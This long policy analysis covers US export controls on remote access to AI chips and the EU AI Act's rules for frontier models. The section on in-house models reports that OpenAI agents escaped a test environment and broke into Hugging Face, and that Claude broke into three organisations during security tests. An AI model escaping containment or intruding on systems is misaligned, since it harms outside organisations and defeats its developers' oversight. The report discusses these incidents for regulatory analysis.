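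The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) unusually described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council when it announced the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that agencies in Washington were split over whether to issue the rule at all.

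### When a data centre needs a licence

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, when three things are true:

1. The chips are going to a data centre outside the United States.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5).
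3. The person supplying the chips knows this, or has reason to think it highly probable.

The 12 million limit applies to all of a data centre's customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries together. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s from one centre in Johor would together exceed the limit, although none would come close alone.

BIS also adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one large cluster over several buildings. It seems a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites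 might turn them into linked data centres. But it could run ten separate experiments, or serve a finished model to customers from ten places.

A seller must also now be able to show BIS what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in a barred country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

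This presumption shifts much of the enforcement to private companies. BIS does not need an inspector in Jakarta if Nvidia's distributors refuse to supply any operator that won't disclose its customers. The checks will also cover customers with no connection to China, which may include Indonesian banks and government agencies, if only to establish who owns them. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect describes this arrangement well.

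The control also applies to chips after their sale. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs its permission. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original purchase. The operator also cannot rely on BIS's usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

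Data centres that already provided significant computing power to barred companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case and does not allow the usual licence exceptions.

BIS exempts one kind of work, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a customer sees. The system must do nothing else, and the parties must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent any number of chips in Singapore to rank its products, but must stay within the limit if it uses them to write product descriptions. BIS says that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat". This is one of the few places in the American controls where officials sort AI by what it does rather than by the hardware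 it runs on.

### What a cluster at the limit can do

By National Law Review's figures, the limit of 12 million TPP is just under the combined score of 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A data centre could therefore rent out up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS itself did not explain the limit in terms of hardware.

TPP can be used to calculate how long such a cluster would take to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the peak speed in trillions of operations a second. The calculation below assumes 16-bit numbers and a cluster that achieves 35% of its peak speed.

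- Peak speed: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second
- Speed achieved: 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35 = about 2.6 × 10^17 operations a second
- Time needed: 10^25 ÷ (2.6 × 10^17) = about 3.8 × 10^7 seconds, or 440 days

At 40% of peak, the share assumed for the Diffusion Rule's caps, it would still take more than a year. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 years at 35%. A Chinese developer could not keep up with the leading American companies on a cluster of this size. BIS intended this, and says the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

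The limit looks less strict given what Chinese developers have done with modest hardware. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of work but slower connections between chips. That run would take 757 chips about five months. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the theoretical speed of these chips and would cut the 440 days above to about 220. The V3 figure leaves out earlier experiments, and a model from 2024 is far behind the best of 2026. Still, a determined company could train a useful model within the limit, though not a leading one.

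Many dangerous uses need much less computing power than training a model. Retraining an open model to remove its refusals takes a small fraction of the computation used to train it. A compressed copy of Kimi K2 runs on four H200s, so a cluster just under the 757-chip limit could run nearly 190 copies, each serving many users at once. The limit is very loose if the main worry is a group using a finished model for hacking or for advice on pathogens, but fairly tight if the worry is Chinese companies training the next generation of models.

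The rule does not separate these two worries. Above the limit, a data centre needs a licence whether its Chinese customer is training a frontier model or running a translation service. Only recommender systems are exempt. Below the limit, BIS does not ask what the customer is doing, though its older controls on military users and weapons still apply. For licences above the limit, BIS has set no maximum and named no dangerous capability that would lead it to refuse, so the risk level there will depend on individual licensing decisions.

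The new limit is also oddly strict compared with the sales described earlier. The 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for Alibaba are about a hundred times the number that a data centre in Malaysia can rent to all its Chinese customers combined without a licence. A government worried about misuse could reasonably prefer the rented chips, because a data centre can record who uses them and cut off a customer, but has no control over a chip in Hangzhou.

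Without any licence, condition or report, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow to be sold to China. If selling a Blackwell chip to a Chinese company is too dangerous, it is hard to see why the same company should be free to use ten thousand of them over the internet. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued for the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that the country's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's lead.

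### Five countries and the exemption for American companies

The second part of the rule depends on where chips go, regardless of who rents them. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A hospital group in Bangkok that wants an H100 server to analyse its own scans would generally need American permission, even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

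BIS gives the same reason for listing all five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The import figures offer some support for this in the four Southeast Asian countries but do not prove it, since much of the hardware served the renting business that BIS's own advice had appeared to permit. National Law Review does not include Brazil among the countries whose imports jumped, so a jump in imports cannot explain why it is on the list.

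According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the commerce secretary may add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The commerce secretary could therefore add a country without any input from the State Department, the part of the American government that country's diplomats deal with.

BIS will decide on licences case by case. It will consider American national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Thai company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on its government's export controls and cooperation with BIS.

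The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier reports each month on the chips it has sent. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American company that rents chips to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia faces the same 12 million TPP limit as a Malaysian company. The limit does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The table shows how the two parts of the rule combine.

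| Case | Licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company buys H100s for a data centre in Malaysia with only local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American company does the same | No, if the supplier reports monthly |
| American company in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese customers | Yes, because of the customers |
| German company in Germany rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese customers | Yes, because of the customers |
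| American company in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese customers | No |

The last row is hard to reconcile with a concern about what Chinese companies do with computing power, because a model that a Chinese developer trains in Virginia is as capable as one it trains in Johor. American officials could justify the difference by pointing out that they can inspect a data centre in Virginia, order it to cut off a customer and prosecute its managers, but they have not used these powers to set a similar limit at home.

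The exemption in the second row favours American companies, much as BIS's list of approved buyers in the UAE does. If two neighbouring data centres in Johor had the same locks, guards and customers, only the American-owned one could buy the newest chips without waiting for permission. American operators already lead investment in data centres abroad, and the exemption gives customers in the five countries another reason to choose them.

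Local operators also stand to lose business that they built up while it seemed legal. For example, a Malaysian company that rents half of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies would, without a licence, have to cut the number it rents to them from 5,000 to 757 and find new customers for about 42% of its capacity. Malaysian universities or start-ups might benefit from renting some of that capacity at a lower price. But the operator borrowed and built because it expected Chinese demand, and other customers in the region may not want that much computing power.

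BIS also tightened its rules for chip factories, because a Chinese company can design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. Factories must now presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the designer has approved or authorised status, and they have fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is from one of the five countries. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised" either, and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A Singaporean start-up that designs its own AI chip to avoid depending on Nvidia is therefore subject to another American rule when a factory in Taiwan makes the chip.

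### Whether BIS has the legal authority

The dispute is about whether BIS can use its accepted power over the sale of an H100 to control a service that the buyer later provides.

BIS has a respectable argument that the rule regulates the chips and affects renting only indirectly. Export law has long depended on what a buyer will do with an item as well as on what the item is, so a pump that a brewery can buy freely may need a licence if it is going to a weapons plant. By the same reasoning, BIS can refuse to let chips go to a data centre that will use them for Chinese customers. In the rule, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a passage that The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch.

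This works well for new sales. A seller who knows about the Chinese customers needs a licence before shipping, and an operator that dislikes the condition can decline to buy. The argument is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns. If a Thai operator signs a contract with a Chinese customer, no chip moves or changes hands. BIS has to say that the chips have been transferred because their use has changed, but the new use is a service that BIS had said was outside the export regulations. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old advice considerably without entirely overturning it.

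WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law to control remote access. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would give relief from. It adds that BIS does not define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million limit.

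The most disputed part is how BIS interprets its October 2023 rule, which required a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China. Most of the industry took this to mean chips that a Chinese company would own. BIS now says that it also covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the only or main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves.

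A Malaysian data centre that opened in 2024 and rented 60% of its chips to one Chinese company would therefore have involved a violation from the start. At the time, BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not an export, and its May 2025 guidance treated such work as a warning sign but did not forbid it outright. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier projects "contestable". National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing.

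An operator in Malaysia or Thailand has little chance to test these arguments. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue American agencies. A company could still argue that BIS exceeded its powers, but only in an American court and while depending on BIS for its next shipment of chips. Most operators will probably comply first, even if their lawyers think the rule is unlawful.

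The rule also stretches the usual grounds for jurisdiction, which are territory and nationality. When a Malaysian company in Johor rents computing power to a Chinese customer, only the technology inside the chip connects the service to the United States. The company can also face conflicting duties if Malaysian law or the company's contracts protect customer information that an American seller now has to collect.

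### Compliance and agreement in the five countries

Besides relying on companies, BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It lists what they may face: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. Import restrictions would reach well beyond AI, so a Thai exporter of car parts could suffer because of a data centre it has no connection to.

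Washington's threats and licence criteria give the five governments good reasons to cooperate whether or not they think the limit is right, so their cooperation is poor evidence that they agree with it. A government would show agreement more clearly if it adopted a similar limit for its own reasons, or kept one after the pressure had gone.

Malaysia had begun to tighten its controls before the November rule. In July 2025, it began requiring permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips. In the week before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The disclosure requirement may serve Malaysian aims as well as American ones, because Washington wants to know about chip imports and Malaysian data centres compete with homes and factories for electricity.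 It does not limit how much computing power a Malaysian company may rent to Chinese customers.

Singapore has distinguished more openly between complying with American export controls and agreeing with them. In 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud under Singapore's own law, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Ministers said at the time that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use their links with Singapore to get round them. This position protects the country's reputation as a place to do business without endorsing any particular American limit. The new rule makes the position harder to maintain, because renting chips to Chinese customers involves no deception, and Singapore would have to help enforce a policy it did not choose.

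Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil face the same choice between helping BIS and risking worse access to chips. Brazil has less reason than the others to see the problem as its own, since the surge in imports happened on the other side of the world. It is also the largest economy of the five and could use its market as leverage, but it would be bargaining over a requirement already in force.

A government could also accept the rule's aim but dispute its method. Malaysia might agree that an unidentified foreign customer should not be able to train a powerful model in Johor, but object that the same customer can do so in Virginia. It might prefer a limit on training runs, which would allow its companies to host a Chinese translation service but not a frontier developer. It could also want a stricter rule that covered dangerous uses by customers from any country, including the United States. BIS's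 limit would meet none of these preferences, because it depends on how much computing power a data centre rents out and where its customers are based.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect. The five governments can comment too, as they could on the Diffusion Rule.

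## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act requires a company that offers a powerful model in the EU to assess and reduce the model's dangers, but unlike the American export controls, it does not require a licence before a sale.

In 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed regulating AI according to its use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which companies can build into thousands of products. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts how governments and the European Parliament filled the gap before negotiations ended in December 2023. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had pointed out the gap in 2021.

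The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Whom the Act reaches outside Europe

Article 2 of the Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider has an office in Europe. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. A company in São Paulo that sells access to its model to a customer in Lisbon is therefore a provider under the Act, as is a company in Hangzhou that offers Europeans a free download to promote its paid services. Most providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, whom the Commission can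 contact.

The Act reaches further for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. It covers a foreign company that never sells its system in Europe if people use the system's output there. A recruitment firm in Bangalore that uses AI to rank candidates for a German employer could come under the Act.

A developer can still stay outside the rules, and the law firm Weil advises American providers who want to do so to exclude EU use in their contracts. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. A start-up in Nairobi that did this could owe the Commission documents about a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

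### Models that stay in-house

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. Its testing partner Irregular had mistakenly left Claude connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If the Act covers only models on the market, it might not cover that one.

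Lawyers usually read the Act as not covering models that a company uses only internally. Their main evidence is Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that come before the Act's articles. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. Weil concludes that the Act generally doesn't apply to internal use, but does when one of those conditions fails.

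*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read Article 2 that would bring in-house models under the Act. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. One reading relies on the Act's coverage of AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU. A Californian developer arguably does this if it lets its engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model to write code.

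One objection is that the Act might not cover internal use of a model, because Article 2 refers to putting *systems* into service but, for *models*, only to placing them on the market. Apollo Research replies that leading developers connect the models they use internally to tools and give them permissions, which makes them systems, and that Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market.

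The reply is reasonable, but the same recital contains the exemption for internal processes, so much depends on what counts as essential for providing a product. A model that summarises staff meetings is not essential, but one that writes much of the code for the next commercial model probably is. Andrš finds the question especially important for AI that helps to build new AI. A court could rule either way, because recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves.

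The companies have a further defence because Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the tests beyond the Commission's reach. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face" (translated from Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

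The official's argument has an obvious weakness, since Article 2 depends on whether a model is supplied, not on the harm it causes. OpenAI did not supply anything to the EU market when its agents broke into a server. The Commission has better arguments. If a model in the tests was already on sale in Europe, the exemption for testing before release no longer covers it. Article 55 also requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

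Whether the Act covers in-house models also matters to people outside Europe. If it doesn't, the Commission cannot require safeguards on the models a developer is still testing, which may be its most capable and least restricted. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, explicitly mentions internal use, as Apollo Research points out, but few other laws do.

### The 10^25 threshold and the duties in Article 55

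Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence only have to do the last two, but this exception does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

A model belongs in this category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that passes the 10^25 threshold is presumed to qualify. Its provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the category, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the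 panel can issue an alert, and the criteria include a model's size and number of registered users.

The threshold is a rough filter. DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, shows how a strong model can pass under it:

- At full speed on 16-bit numbers: 2.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = about 10^25 operations
- At 40% of full speed: about 4 × 10^24 operations
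- At 40%, if the chips used faster 8-bit numbers throughout: about 8 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's V3 was one of the strongest open models when it was released, but by this estimate its final training run stayed below the threshold. The Commission would have had to designate V3 individually for the Act's rules on the most capable models to apply.

The threshold may also cover too many models. Article 56 of the Act called for a Code of Practice that providers could follow to show compliance, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the safety work wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the extra duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add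 criteria based on what models can do.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level".
3. Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
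4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level", and the Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market. Many such risks would cross borders, so a safeguard against a model helping someone make a virus protects people in Kenya as well as in France. But a provider whose model was likely to disrupt an election only in Kenya could argue that Article 55 does not require it to address that risk.

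### How the Code fills in the duties

The Code is voluntary, but most of the leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter. The Commission and the EU's member states confirmed the Code as an adequate way to comply. The safety chapter turns Article 55 into specific tasks, some with figures.

For incident reports it sets deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model had a part in the incident:

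- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fit the five-day category, if the Act applies to the models involved. Companies send the reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The chapter does not require a company to warn the government of a country outside the EU, even if the victims live there.

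A company has to defend its models against at least a group of about ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It must also plan for dishonest employees and any other attackers it expects. Foreign intelligence services have far more money than that, and the American government said it was worried about them when it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from Fable 5. A company must be able to stop them only if it should expect them, and a leading developer surely should.

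A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. The Diffusion Rule has a similar exemption for model weights. Both exemptions give the developer of the most capable open model, probably a Chinese company, influence over how carefully other developers must guard their models.

### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Each signatory writes a safety and security framework describing how it will manage the dangers of its models. The signatory then goes through four steps before putting a model on the market.

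1. It identifies the dangers. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, but it can also be a single word such as "moderate".
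3. It compares each estimate with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and leaves a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards.
4. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Until the risk is acceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it.

The criteria in the third step are usually tiers. For each of the four risks a company must assess, it has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

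The chapter requires each company to define a risk tier that its model has not reached. But the company decides where that tier begins, and it can define a higher one when its model gets close. The chapter sets no tiers of its own and no maximum probability for any harm.

The company gives the AI Office its full framework and, for each model, a report justifying its decision to go ahead. The report must state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so that officials have something specific to check later. The company normally has to submit the report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the framework or the report before the launch, so OpenAI can start selling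 a model in Europe on the day it sends its report to Brussels.

### OpenAI's limits for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI signed the Code, and its Preparedness Framework is a good example of how a company defines its tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the April 2025 version of that framework, which came out three months before the Code, and with Anthropic's framework from May 2025. Both companies therefore chose these limits before European officials had a final text to judge them against.

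OpenAI has two tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself carry out the whole process of making one when connected to laboratory equipment.

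OpenAI releases a High model only with safeguards that it judges sufficient to minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in this field as a precaution, and released it with extra safeguards.

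METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses "unacceptable" in the same way. Its template for a framework under an earlier draft of the Code describes an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". A company might therefore still sell models that reach a level of danger it has called "unacceptable".

OpenAI's tiers fit the Code's format because they describe what a model can do and include a tier that most models have not reached. They work less well as a measurable limit on risk. Two careful testers could disagree about whether help is "meaningful". OpenAI gives a figure for how severe the harm is, but not for how likely it is allowed to be once safeguards are in place. A yearly chance of either one in a thousand or one in a million might therefore count as sufficiently minimised.

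OpenAI also says it may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stricter than the competitor's. The Code would require OpenAI to update its framework, explain why, and show that the risk was still acceptable, but it would not clearly prevent the change.

OpenAI's framework counts thousands of deaths in any country as severe harm, while the AI Act covers risks to the EU. Kenyans might therefore have more protection on paper under the framework than under Article 55, but OpenAI can change the framework at any time.

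### Who sets the risk level

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that providers initially decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can overrule them. CSET defends this arrangement, arguing that companies must fix their criteria in advance and so cannot adjust them when a profitable launch is at stake.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. A company must finalise its framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a model, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on sale. By then it may well have seen early test results. It can also revise the framework later if it records what it changed and why.

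The Code restricts the company's choice in other ways. The tiers must be "appropriate", the methods must be at least state of the art, and the company must explain why its criteria keep every risk acceptable. A regulator can enforce these terms. The Commission could tell a provider that its tier for biological weapons is too high, test the model itself, and order the company to add safeguards or take the model off the EU market. The Commission would then be setting a risk level, even if it never published a number.

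So far it has not used these powers to reject a company's criteria. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This standard is stricter than the Code, which lets a company sell a model with very dangerous abilities if its safeguards are good enough. It would also reward companies for keeping quiet about dangers.

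There are good reasons to let companies set the first limits on risk. They know their models best, there is no agreed method for measuring these risks, and a number written into law in 2024 could already be out of date. But two providers can accept different chances of the same disaster, and each has a financial interest in finding its own risk acceptable. The more permissive company exposes the whole public to its higher risk, because a virus or a cyberattack does not only affect that company's customers.

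Governments outside the EU have even less influence. A company's framework must say whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to release models, but the company can comply by saying that it doesn't. The company may publish only a summary of its framework and model reports, so the full versions stay with the AI Office. The experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to bring what it learns into international discussions, as far as trade secrets and security allow. A state outside the EU would gain more from the full reports than from most of what it can find out for itself.

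### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

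In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but only in the EU market. The developer could still sell the model in Brazil or Indonesia, or choose to withdraw it everywhere.

Another regulation, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has been in force since August 10. It sets out how companies must give the Commission technical access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine is imposed. Anthropic had no comparable chance to respond before the American order in June took effect.

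The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees for the whole office and is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' claims, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

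The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq to August 29. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office.

The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, and accounts of who received what differ slightly. Many reports mention requests to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published summaries of their training data, and the AI Office asked them about copyright and transparency. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety, security, outside testing and model monitoring. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).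 Their inclusion shows that the Commission is prepared to apply the Act to developers in a country that had no say in it.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to an October Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. On October 9, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

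Both companies had replied by November 24, according to KultureGeek. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month, or possibly in January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. It has not fined anyone under these rules.

Formal proceedings would test the research exemption and might force the Commission to say what level of risk it considers acceptable during testing. They would also involve a dispute with Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its new powers anyway.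 Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". If the Commission holds back, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own judgements of acceptable risk will stand in Europe and everywhere else.

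## How far the EU's AI rules have spread beyond Europe

The AI Act gives the European Commission power over models on the EU market. People in Kenya or Brazil feel its effects mainly if companies choose to follow European rules elsewhere, or if other governments copy them. Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect predicts that both will often happen.

### The 2022 prediction

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread both through companies applying the rules outside the EU and through other governments adopting similar ones.

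Whether EU rules spread de facto, without other countries adopting them, depends on two decisions by companies. A company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving once it has to comply. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. The rules spread this way only if the company stays and sells one version. A second version can be expensive, because engineers may have to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of software.

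Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to spread abroad mostly for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, which the Commission estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The draft AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it might still shape these models, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default.

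They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially those of countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government, and that California might plausibly copy some of it.

### Europe's market and its regulators

Bradford's first condition is a market too valuable for companies to leave. Europe is such a market for American developers, but hardly for Chinese ones. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese chatbots 0.03%. In Germany, more than 76% of companies that use AI rely on American models, 2% on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen. The traffic figures miss people who download a Chinese model and run it themselves, but those users usually pay the developer nothing. A Chinese developer would therefore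 lose little revenue if the Commission barred it from Europe.

Her condition that a rule's target cannot move holds for consumers, but it is less useful against a developer that publishes its model's weights from China and has no office or paying customers in the EU. The Commission can declare the model illegal to supply, but it would struggle to collect a fine or remove the copies.

Bradford's theory also requires institutions with the skill and power to enforce the rules. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for the training-data summaries providers must publish. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that about a third were absent. The lab found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models.

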